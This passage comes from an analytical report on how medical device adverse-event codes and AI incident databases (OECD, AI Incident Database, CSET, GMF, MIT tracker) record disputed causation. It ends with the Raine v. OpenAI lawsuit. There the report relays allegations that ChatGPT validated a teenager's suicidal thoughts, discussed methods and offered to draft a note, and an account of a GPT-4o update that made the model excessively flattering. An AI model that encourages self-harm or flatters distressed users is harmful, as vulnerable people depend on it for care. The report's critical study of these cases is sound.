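One of the guide's examples concerns AI software that flags chest X-rays showing possible pneumonia, so that doctors review them sooner. The software failed to flag the X-ray of a 73-year-old patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Doctors diagnosed the pneumonia late, and the patient needed intensive care.

IMDRF gives only the final codes for this case. The two earlier stages in the table are hypothetical, based on the assumption that the hospital at first reports only the missed X-ray and the delay.

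| | Initial report | Follow-up | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed problem | A090803, False Negative Result | Same | Same |
| Component | G02008, Computer Software | Same | Same |
| Signs or conditions | E2401, Insufficient Information | E0733, Pneumonia | Same |
| Consequences | F04, Delay to Diagnosis | Adds F05, Delay to Treatment/Therapy, and F07, Exacerbation of Existing Condition | Adds F13, Misdiagnosis/Misclassification, and F30, Disease Progression |
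| Type of investigation | B21, Not Yet Determined | B15, Analysis of Information Provided by User/Third Party; B24, Event History Log Review | Same |
| Findings | C21, Results Pending | Same | C1010, Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Problem Identified |
| Conclusion | D16, Not Yet Available | Same | D19, Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process |

The investigation found that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had treated patterns common in COPD as normal variation. If the logs had been lost and the company had found nothing else, the final codes might instead have been C20, "No Findings Available", and D15, "Cause Not Established", but the code for the observed problem would have been the same.

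Even the final codes leave part of the causal question open. D19 records why the software missed the pneumonia, but not whether the patient would have avoided intensive care if the software had flagged it. That depends on how much sooner a doctor would have looked at the X-ray and how well the patient would have responded to earlier treatment. The conclusion links the event to a fault in the product, but a but-for test also requires linking that fault to the harm. The code for pneumonia could also give the false impression that the software caused the pneumonia, which the patient already had when the software analysed the image.

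### When nobody finds the cause

Several codes cover investigations that end without a clear cause. The table paraphrases *Cause Not Established* and related entries from CISMeF, a catalogue of medical terms run by Rouen University Hospital that reproduces the FDA's definitions. The FDA has its own numbers for the codes.

| Outcome | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cause Not Established | D15 (FDA 4315) | The findings don't lead to a clear conclusion about the cause |
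| Cause Linked to Device but Unable to Trace More Specifically | D1501 | The problem lies in the device, but nobody could tell whether the design, the manufacturing or a component was at fault |
| Cause Traced to Non-Device Related Factors | FDA 4310 | Something other than the device or its use caused the event |
| Malfunction Observed Without Conclusive Finding | C24 (FDA 4256) | Investigators verified the malfunction but couldn't explain it |
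| Unable to Exclude Device Problem | FDA 4322 | The findings neither confirm the reported problem nor rule it out |
| Device Problem Excluded | C1902 (FDA 4323) | The findings clearly show that the device had no problem |

IMDRF uses "Cause Not Established" both for the patient monitor, which the manufacturer had good evidence was working properly, and for a dialysis machine that failed to warn of air in a line. In the dialysis case, the company had almost nothing to examine because it received neither the machine nor its logs. The WHO-UMC system for drug reactions would classify the monitor case as "unlikely" and the dialysis case as "unassessable". To tell them apart in device reports, a reader also has to check the findings code, which is C1902 for the monitor and C20 for the dialysis machine. This doesn't work for older reports, because C1902 was introduced only in the 2026 release (IMDRF,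 2026).

The code hierarchy can also distort trend analysis. D1501 sits under D15, and IMDRF encourages analysts to combine related codes when they look for trends. Combining these two would put devices that were at fault in the same group as devices that worked.

Some of the guide's examples are hard to reconcile with its definitions. In one, a metal plate in a patient's leg broke and the company reported that it could not determine the root cause, but the guide codes the case as "Cause Traced to Component Failure" (D02). In another, investigators decided that factors outside an implanted defibrillator had caused electrical noise, but the guide uses "Cause Not Established" rather than the code for non-device factors. If the regulators' experts code cases this way, companies probably do too, so a researcher who counts conclusion codes should also read at least a sample of the written accounts.

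### What the public database can't show

The FDA publishes US device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million of these reports a year. It is moving them to a new system, AEMS, which also covers drugs and vaccines. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the target for adding devices, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) shows that people were still using MAUDE in July. The move does not change companies' duty to report.

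FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often an event happens, whether it is becoming more common or whether one device is safer than another. The database doesn't record how often people use each device. If one device has 200 reports from a million uses and another has 20 reports from 10,000 uses, the second has ten times the reporting rate despite having fewer reports. Even the rates would be hard to compare if one company reported more diligently than the other.

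The FDA cautions that a report may not be enough to confirm that the device caused the event, especially if nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. Many reports identify no fault. In FDA counts for June to October 2026, covering all kinds of devices, "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" was the third most common problem code, with 71,178 uses. "Insufficient Device Problem Information" was used 17,327 times.

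These limits matter when a company adds AI to an existing product. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation from February 2026, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that gained a machine-learning algorithm in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has received more since, but the count alone isn't enough to tell whether the algorithm made surgery more dangerous, surgeons used the system more often, or news of the change made people more willing to report.

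### Studies of AI devices in the database

Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices to see whether the AI could have contributed to the reported problem. They judged 108 (25.2%) potentially related to AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to decide. The remaining 173 (about 40%) were presumably unrelated.

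Any single percentage would be misleading because 148 events were undecidable. The share potentially related to AI would be 25% if none of them were related to it and 60% if all of them were. Neither figure is the share of events to which AI contributed, because "potentially related" is a weaker claim. The study is now old and this group of devices is growing fast, but no later study appears to have sorted a larger sample in the same way.

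A Macquarie University team classified 266 safety events from six years of FDA reports by type of problem. According to the university's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems acquiring the data that the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. About 16% of the reports involved harm to a patient, and problems with how people used the device were relatively more common in those cases. The results suggest that looking only for faulty algorithms would miss most problems involving medical AI.

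*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two types of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may report more carefully than others, so the count doesn't show that these products are unsafe.

Reports about AI devices were also less complete than reports about devices in general. The event date was missing from 32% of AI device reports, compared with 21.9% overall, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 12.7%. No AI device report gave the event's location, though 90.1% of all device reports also left it out. Location is particularly useful for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients.

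Only two of the 943 reports had the event type "Death". Both concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither written account gave any reason to think the monitor was involved. Someone who counted event types without reading the accounts would therefore report two deaths linked to AI devices without evidence for the link.

Babic and colleagues also object to the classification of a report about heart-scan software as "Injury", because they say the device itself did not cause the harm. A patient received a negative result and later had serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its investigation blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software. The objection seems too strict. US reporting rules also cover user error, so the company was probably right to file the report. But readers can easily mistake the event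 type, which reflects an early suspicion, for the result of the investigation.

### Missing information and recalls

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI-enabled devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them. The researchers searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for each device and grouped the problems using the IMDRF's A codes. Two researchers coded the European notices independently and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80. That is higher than most results for judging whether a drug caused a reaction, perhaps because it is easier to agree on what went wrong than on what caused it.

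The study found that companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, 2.6% of those with one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. Companies had recalled 9 of the 18 devices with an "insufficient information" code (A26), compared with 34 of the 885 others. After adjusting for other characteristics, the estimated rate of recall was about three times as high for devices with this code, but the 95% interval ran from 0.90 to 12.87 times, so the true difference could be very large or nonexistent.

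The model appears to count a problem no matter when somebody reported it, so some reports may have followed a recall rather than preceded it. The result therefore doesn't show that vague reports predict recalls, but it does suggest that analysts shouldn't discard reports with insufficient information as noise.

The researchers found no report or safety notice for 826 of the devices, yet companies had recalled 22 of these, just over half of all the recalled devices. The researchers may have missed some matches because they searched by name, but an absence of reports is only weak evidence that a device is safe.

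A separate study in JAMA Health Forum linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so neither independently confirms the other. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a company can recall a device before it injures anyone or leave a harmful one on sale.

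### Why the categories fit AI badly

A wrong prediction, unlike a broken catheter, is not necessarily a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. The device may still be working properly, because a well-calibrated model would be wrong about one in five such patients. If it gave 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 had the disease, something would clearly be wrong. But that fault would show up only across the whole group, and each device report describes a single event. A hospital could therefore have a badly calibrated model without any individual case that anyone would recognise as a malfunction.

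A device's contribution is harder to judge when its effect depends on the people who use it. Most diagnostic software advises a clinician, who may follow, misread or ignore the advice. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors probably wouldn't report it, because nothing broke, and the manufacturer might never learn of the problem. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of US, British and Australian data, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) expected particularly low reporting of indirect harms. People may not connect a harm with the software when it comes through somebody else's decision.

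AI software can also change while its name stays the same. In the pneumonia example, the fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The written account includes this, but the final codes do not. If companies also leave the version out of the account, an analyst could blame an old version for a new fault or combine reports about effectively different products.

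Even finding the relevant reports is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper, describes having to screen reports by hand because standard medical device names do not identify which devices use AI. The paper also found that automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace manual screening. The IMDRF's C1010 and D19 codes mention AI, but companies use them only after concluding that training or validation was at fault, so searching for those codes would miss every case in which the AI's role remained unresolved.

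The FDA may change some of this. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on topics including monitoring after a device goes on sale (FDA, 2026). Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on the model's performance and on changes to training data and conditions of use. Such reports could reveal faults that no single case would show. They wouldn't establish whether the device contributed to a particular patient's injury, so the FDA would still need case reports.

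### When the manufacturer investigates itself

More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, according to RAPS. The manufacturer typically chooses how to investigate, interprets the findings and picks the conclusion code. It may face lawsuits, a costly recall or lost sales if it concludes that its product was at fault.

The codes allow that interest to influence the result. In one IMDRF example, a patient breaks an artificial hip during sport, against the manufacturer's instructions, and the conclusion is "Failure to Follow Instructions" (D1101). In another, a patient puts too much weight on a leg with a metal plate, against the surgeon's instructions, and the conclusion is "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse" (D1108). The facts are similar, but the second label implies that the manufacturer should have expected the behaviour, so a company that can defend either label has a reason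 to choose the first.

Companies also publicly dispute reports about AI devices. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents involving one of its heart devices, according to Patsnap, a research data company. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all the reports and found only one abnormal heart rhythm that the device had missed. It said other incidents involved the display of data rather than the AI. Outsiders would need the underlying recordings to check whether this is true. A confusing display could also harm a patient whose doctor misread it, even if the algorithm worked perfectly.

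It still makes sense to let manufacturers investigate. They hold the logs, design records, training data and complaints from other customers. A hospital could have noticed that the software missed one case of pneumonia, but it could hardly have found the gap in the training data or linked the fault to an update. Manufacturers can also fix the fault. And with over two million reports a year, no regulator could investigate them all.

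Manufacturers don't always minimise their product's role. The heart-scan company reported an injury even though it later blamed an analyst. Manufacturers also struggle to get information from others. The glucose monitor's maker recorded that one user refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another report, several attempts to contact the user went unanswered. An independent investigator might have had no more success. But the public record can't show how many events companies wrongly decided not to report, because companies keep their reasons in their own files.

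Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. Independence would help, but the timing seems wrong, since a possible danger would stay out of the record while investigators worked. It would be better to report the suspicion first and have somebody independent check the most serious cases before the company closes them. The checker would need access to the company's logs and the exact version of the software, because otherwise they would have only the company's own account to review.

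Hospitals could provide some of the missing outside evidence. As part of its work with the FDA, the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI is recruiting US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, also urged hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. A hospital that kept its own copy of the software's outputs could compare them with later diagnoses without relying on the manufacturer.

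## What AI incident databases now record about cause

An assessor of a disputed case needs to record whether the AI system contributed, how it did so, and how sure the assessor is. No major AI incident scheme has separate fields for all three. Most also lack the separate fields that medical device reports have for the first suspicion and the later findings. Different schemes would therefore record the same facts of the constructed chatbot case quite differently.

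### The OECD's mandatory question

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) present a common reporting format that the OECD wants governments and others to use. They collected 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

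The third criterion covers the system's relation to the incident. Submitters choose one or more of six categories and can add an explanation. They can also choose "other" and specify what they mean. The table condenses the definitions and examples in the framework's Annex C.

| Involvement | Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct cause | The system is the primary reason for the incident, through a malfunction or wrong output | A self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes |
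| Direct | Contributing factor | The system played a supportive or secondary role | A traffic management system adds to congestion during an emergency response |
| Direct | Failure to act | The system did not detect or respond to something it was expected to handle | A fraud detector misses suspicious transactions |
| Indirect | Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depends on the system too much or misuses it, or somebody uses a working system maliciously | A physician accepts a wrong treatment suggestion; somebody uses a security system's facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
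| Indirect | Human error | A developer, operator or user makes a mistake, though the system itself may work as intended | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data; an operator misreads a recommendation; a driver stops a car from changing lanes to avoid a collision |
| Indirect | Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks existing law | A system violates data protection law |

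The list covers many of the roles an AI system can play, including ones that a search for malfunctions would miss. But the categories don't all classify the same thing. "Direct cause" and "contributing factor" are partly about how much the system contributed, "failure to act" is about how it contributed, and "failure to comply with legal frameworks" is a legal judgement. Submitters can choose several categories, but they can't state how large a contribution was without also choosing a label that implies something else. For example, "direct cause" requires a malfunction or wrong output, which excludes a system that did great harm while working as designed.

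In the chatbot case, the man's family might choose "contributing factor" because of the alleged encouragement, and "failure to act" because they think the chatbot should have responded differently to his distress. The company accepts that he used the chatbot but denies that this made a difference. It would struggle to find a category, because every one listed assumes that the system or its use played some part. A journalist who didn't know whom to believe would also struggle, because no category means "disputed" or "unknown".

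The journalist and the company could both choose "other" and explain. Anyone who read the report would then see the dispute, but an analyst who counted the categories would not. One submitter might write "disputed", another "alleged by the family" and a third "lawsuit pending". Because the question is mandatory, a submitter in a hurry may choose "contributing factor" as the mildest option, which makes a suspicion look like a finding.

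The framework requires submitters to state their relation to the incident, for example as an affected person or as somebody affiliated with the system's developer, so a reader could see that the family chose one category and the company another. The OECD planned to let people submit reports to its incident monitor in this format and add to existing reports, but the framework has no procedure for combining conflicting accounts of the same death.

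### "Allegedly" in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database's editors mostly express doubt about cause through their wording. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs them to admit an event only if the harm would probably not have happened, or would have happened quite differently, without the AI system. This but-for test is stricter than the database's definition of an incident suggests. Applied literally, it could exclude the chatbot case, because nobody knows whether the man would have died anyway.

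However, the guide's governing principle is that the database records public allegations and does not independently settle every factual claim, so editors presumably apply the test to the family's account. The guide also lists "repeated harmful interaction" among the things to look for in chatbot cases, and four months of daily conversations could well meet that description.

An editor might title the entry "Chatbot Allegedly Encouraged Man's Suicidal Thoughts Before His Death". Under the guide, the wording would change with the formal status of the claim:

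- While a lawsuit is pending, editors use words such as "allegedly" or "reportedly".
- If the company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing, they state what it admitted and remain cautious about contested causation.
- If the company settles without an admission, they keep describing the underlying wrongdoing as alleged.
- If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state the finding directly.

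These rules are easy to apply and prevent overstated claims, but they follow the legal process rather than the strength of the evidence. A case with complete logs showing encouragement and a case that rests on one relative's memory would both be "alleged" until a court ruled or the company admitted something. "Allegedly" can also leave unclear which part of the account is in doubt. Both sides agree that the man died and that he used the chatbot, so an analyst who treated the whole entry as an allegation would be doubting undisputed facts.

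The rest of the entry may not clear this up. A description is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters covering the event, the AI's role, the harm and any important response. There's room for the company's claim that the depression came first, but editors don't have to include it. They can also add a note to explain disputed AI involvement. The guide supplies a template for cases in which nobody has publicly identified the model or developer, but not for a case like this one, where the chatbot is known and the dispute is about whether it contributed.

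Editors revise entries when later reporting contradicts earlier claims. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, they may reclassify the entry or remove it. Removal keeps a false claim out of the totals but makes it harder to measure how often first reports are wrong. Medical device reports, by contrast, keep the original observation alongside the later finding.

The guide handles uncertainty more explicitly than the database's earlier method did. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty about cause, and left that to the separate taxonomies that outside groups apply to the entries. They also pointed out that a but-for question sometimes cannot be answered, and that even mandatory reporting would not supply logs that were destroyed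 or never kept.

### CSET's "yes", "no" and "maybe"

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built the taxonomy that comes closest, among those compared here, to recording whether the system contributed. Its annotators answer separate questions about whether tangible harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, and whether "the technology" can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. They answer the first question without considering whether AI was involved, so they can record a death without implying anything about its cause.

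The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines the three answers to the question about the link:

- "Yes" means that the technology was involved in the harm, that its behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and that the harm "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently.
- "No" means that the technology's behaviour cannot be linked to the harm.
- "Maybe" means that the link is unclear.

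The threshold for "yes" is uncertain because CSET has published two versions of it. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires that the harm "would not have occurred" without the AI's behaviour, though the AI need not be the only cause. If the surviving chat logs show clear encouragement, an annotator could reasonably answer "yes" under the field's definition, since the man may have lived if the chatbot had responded differently. Under Hoffmann and Frase's wording, the annotator would have to answer "maybe".

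Two of their examples show what the link question is meant to exclude. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. AI ran the train, but its behaviour had nothing to do with the crash, so they don't count this as an AI harm. They count a self-driving Uber's fatal collision with a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 because the car's model was slow to recognise her. These cases are fairly easy because investigators knew what each machine had done.

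"Maybe" is the obvious answer for the chatbot case, but it doesn't show why the annotator was unsure. Half the logs might be missing, complete logs might support both sides equally, or the annotator might not have found a good enough news report. "No" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that somebody has ruled out a link between the technology's behaviour and the harm or that the evidence is gone. Annotators can explain their answers in notes, but nothing requires them to say why they chose "maybe" for the link.

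CSET's taxonomy also has a field for detrimental content, which includes content that promotes self-harm. The definition covers content that is not harmful in itself but could lead to injury. An annotator could therefore record that the chatbot produced such content and still answer "maybe" on whether it contributed to the death.

Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and others review their work before publication. According to Paeth and colleagues, better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them. They report no agreement rate, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the annotators agreed more often than drug safety assessors do.

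CSET's full definition of AI harm requires an affected entity, a harm or potential harm, an AI system and a direct link between them. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, only 7 of the 15 annotated incidents in health and social work met this definition. The charts don't show how many of the other eight failed because they lacked a direct link.

### What "potential" means in the failure taxonomy

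The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy includes confidence labels, so it seems well suited to disputed cases. Annotators record the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure behind the incident, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known technical failure as one that "almost certainly contributes" to the system's failure, and a potential one as one that "probably contributes".

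Both labels are about why the system failed. They don't express how likely it is that the system contributed to the harm.

Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* includes an example in which a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotation lists limited training data and distributional bias (a skew in the data the system learned from) as technical failures. An annotator who was unsure whether limited training data caused the mistranslation could mark it as "potential", but that label would not express doubt about whether the mistranslation led to the arrest.

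The chatbot case could produce the opposite combination. The taxonomy's list of failures is open, so an annotator could add one for agreeing too readily with a distressed user, and mark it as "known" if it were clear from the surviving logs. A reader would then see a known AI failure recorded with a man's death, even though nobody had established that the failure contributed to the death. If the annotator instead accepted the company's view that the chatbot worked properly, there might be no failure to record.

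The taxonomy also has no label for anything less likely than "probable". If an expert considered a failure a serious possibility, but less likely than not, it would have to go in the comments or be left out. Pittaras and McGregor describe "potential" as "above-average" certainty, without giving a number. By contrast, air accident investigators at the ATSB have told readers what they mean by "probably".

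Annotators often have to infer the failure because news reports give few technical details. Under the proposed procedure, they check which technologies and failures other annotators assigned to earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, and combine this with expert knowledge. For the Facebook case, they could consult an earlier entry about gender bias in Google Translate. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but it relies partly on what usually goes wrong with such systems. The ATSB refused to accept that kind of reasoning as sufficient evidence about a particular crash. An early mistake could also spread if later annotators used it as a guide to similar cases.

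The taxonomy's strength is that annotators attach the passages that support each label and can explain their reasoning, so other experts can check the label and upgrade or downgrade it as they learn more. Pittaras and McGregor also treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose, not just as an error to remove. In their early work, about half the labels were "known" and half were "potential".

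Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy fits badly when AI causes harm without a technical fault, as many deepfakes do. The police officer's misuse of a licence-plate reader would be another example.

### A language model assigns the MIT tracker's labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a taxonomy that researchers originally designed for AI risks to the incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, it has three causal fields:

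- Entity: whether a human, an AI or something else is responsible for the risk
- Intent: intentional, unintentional or other
- Timing: before deployment, after deployment or other

These fields work well for a typical deepfake scam, in which a person deliberately uses a deployed system to steal money. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the tracker, reports that about half of all incidents are labeled "intentional" and only 2% took place before deployment. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was generating deepfake videos.

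The entity, intent and timing labels work badly for the chatbot case, where only the timing is clear. Labeling the entity "AI" seems to support the family. If the label is "human", readers can't tell whether it means the man or the people who built the chatbot. A classifier that took it to mean the man might also label the death "intentional", which would group it with deliberate fraud. "Other" avoids these mistakes but doesn't show that the cause is in dispute.

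The tracker also rates each incident's severity, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", in 13 categories of harm. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page. If no news report mentioned the man's distress before his death, the tracker could rate his psychological harm as negligible.

A language model assigns the labels, using a system built and run by the company Arcola AI. This lets the tracker cover far more incidents than human annotators have. The MIT team has improved the system through spot-checks but warns that some labels probably differ from those experts would choose. The team says the system agrees with the consensus of human experts about as often as two independent experts agree with each other, but it gives no figures and says the article reporting this result is forthcoming.

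That comparison is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it seems. Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the experts' consensus were always right, a model that matched it 68% of the time would be right less often than either expert. The published results would also need to report each field separately. Timing is easy to get right when nearly every incident happened after deployment, so high agreement on timing would be little evidence of how well the model identifies who or what was responsible.

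### The European Commission's staged reports

The European Commission's reporting templates are closer to medical device reports. Companies answer open-ended questions first and give the root cause in the final report. If the chatbot's developer had to report the man's death, it could first describe what it knew about the conversations and say that it was still examining the logs.

Open questions suit a disputed case because the company can describe its doubts instead of choosing a category, but the answers are harder to count. The company also writes both reports, so the family's account may appear only as the company retells it. The heading "Root cause" is awkward when a company concludes that its product made no difference.

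### How the schemes compare

The table summarises what each scheme preserves. "Revision" means what can happen to the classification when better information arrives.

| Scheme | Link recorded | How it expresses doubt | Who decides | Evidence | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Six types of direct and indirect involvement | Free text under "other" | Whoever submits the report | Supporting material, mandatory | Planned additions to existing reports |
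| AI Incident Database entry | AI system "implicated" in the harm | Words such as "allegedly"; optional notes | Editors | Attached news reports and public documents | Editors update, reclassify or remove the entry |
| CSET taxonomy | Whether the technology's behaviour can be linked to the harm | "Maybe" | Two annotators, then reviewers | Reports in the database, with annotators' notes | Readers can report errors, but annotation has stopped |
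| GMF taxonomy | Technical failures behind the system's failure | "Known" or "potential", about the technical failure only | Expert annotators | Quoted passages and reasons | Others can upgrade or downgrade a label |
| MIT tracker | Entity responsible, intent and timing | "Other", which doesn't specifically mean doubt | A language model | Reports in the database | Developers adjust the system after spot-checks |
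| European Commission templates | Open account, then root cause | The company's own words | The company | The company's own investigation | A final report follows the first |

CSET's taxonomy is the only one with a standard answer for cases where the link between system and harm is unclear, and the GMF taxonomy is the only one that ties each label to quoted evidence. An analyst who wanted both features would have to combine the taxonomies, which is possible only for incidents that both groups annotated.

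### Several classifications or one mandatory field

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its editors assume that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. An engineer may want to know which technical fault to fix, while a regulator may care more about who was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues think that different taxonomies can usefully coexist, but that competing definitions of an incident eventually have to be reconciled because they determine legal duties.

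People can also disagree in good faith about a single case, and recording one official answer would hide that disagreement. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, but others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

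The AI Incident Database allows multiple taxonomies, but under its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), a new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, and its definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification. The database therefore mainly collects answers to different questions, whereas the family and the company disagree about the same question, whether the chatbot contributed. Combining a technical failure from one taxonomy with an "intent" label from another would not record their disagreement.

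Perset and colleagues come closest to arguing for one mandatory field. They say countries should agree on a common format now because aligning their reporting systems later would be costly and inefficient. Predefined answers also make reports easier to compare. Hoffmann and Frase warn that when data is fragmented, analysts who use different databases may reach different recommendations without being able to tell why.

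The best practical argument for a mandatory field is that optional classification tends to be incomplete. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Its annotations cover less than a fifth of the database's entries, whose numbering has passed 1,690. The GMF taxonomy covered only 188 incidents in 2024. If the man in the constructed case had died in 2026, his entry would probably have no answer to CSET's question about the link.

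If the OECD's field became mandatory as it stands, submitters who didn't know the answer would have to guess or choose "other". Annotators do use an "unknown" option when they have one. In CSET's first taxonomy, they chose "unclear/unknown" for 44 of 100 incidents when asked whether the event had caused harm or was a near miss, according to figures on the AI Incident Database website. It is often easier to establish whether harm occurred than what caused it, so a question about the AI's contribution might well get even more "unknown" answers.

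A database could require every entry to record an answer to one question about the AI system's contribution, with "disputed" and "unknown" among the options, and still let outside groups add their own taxonomies. The OECD's framework already allows for this, since Perset and colleagues expect other reporting systems to adapt it to their needs.

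## Assessing an AI case step by step

An incident form may offer "disputed" and "unknown" as answers, but someone still has to work out which answer fits. The seven steps below borrow from drug safety, air accident investigation and device reporting. Nobody has tested this combination on AI incidents, so assessors can use it to organise the evidence, but it can't guarantee a correct verdict.

1. Fix the harm event. State what happened, to whom and when, without naming a cause.
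2. Establish involvement and version. Confirm that the system was in use, and record the exact model, version and settings.
3. Build a timeline. Put the person's history, their use of the system, changes to the system and the harm in one dated sequence.
4. Obtain the logs and other records, and note what is missing.
5. List rival causes, including any that could have worked together with the system.
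6. Test the counterfactual. Specify which behaviour to remove and what would replace it, then judge what would probably have happened.
7. Rate the contribution and the confidence separately, and name the role.

The first step affects all the others. In the constructed chatbot case, the man was depressed before he started using the chatbot and died afterwards. The family may mean that the chatbot made his depression worse, which is a different harm event with its own evidence. An assessor who switches between the death, the depression and its worsening partway through will get the timeline wrong.

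The fourth step shouldn't wait its turn, because companies delete logs. It makes sense to ask for them on the first day.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* says that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by late autumn. They allege that it validated those thoughts, drew him away from his family, discussed methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

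The parents give dates for two of the alleged choices. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to stay in them, and that on 12 February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They say that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

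In its answer to the court, OpenAI says that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted by Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. The company says that Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. As a fallback, OpenAI argues that if anything can count as a cause, Adam's own misuse of the product at least partly "caused or contributed to" the harm, according to a passage from the same filing quoted by Futurism, a technology news site.

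As in the constructed case, the main facts on each side are compatible. But to interpret the figure of 100, we also need to know how many messages Adam sent about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026), a paper by psychiatrists and AI researchers, puts that number at over 3,000. That would be roughly one direction to seek help for every 30 such messages. Whether this is a lot depends on when the directions came and what ChatGPT wrote in between.

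The parents' figures are for January and April, on either side of the February change, so they don't show whether his use was already rising before it. Daily counts would show this. Messages with self-harm language increased tenfold, but his overall use grew about as much, so the share of such messages may hardly have changed. The February change could still have been harmful, since many more hours of the same conversation could do harm by themselves.

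It also matters which version of the model was in use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recounts that an update OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Adam Raine had died two weeks earlier, so the update can't explain his death, though it is well known and somebody assessing the case could easily cite it. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o was too agreeable from its launch in May 2024, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

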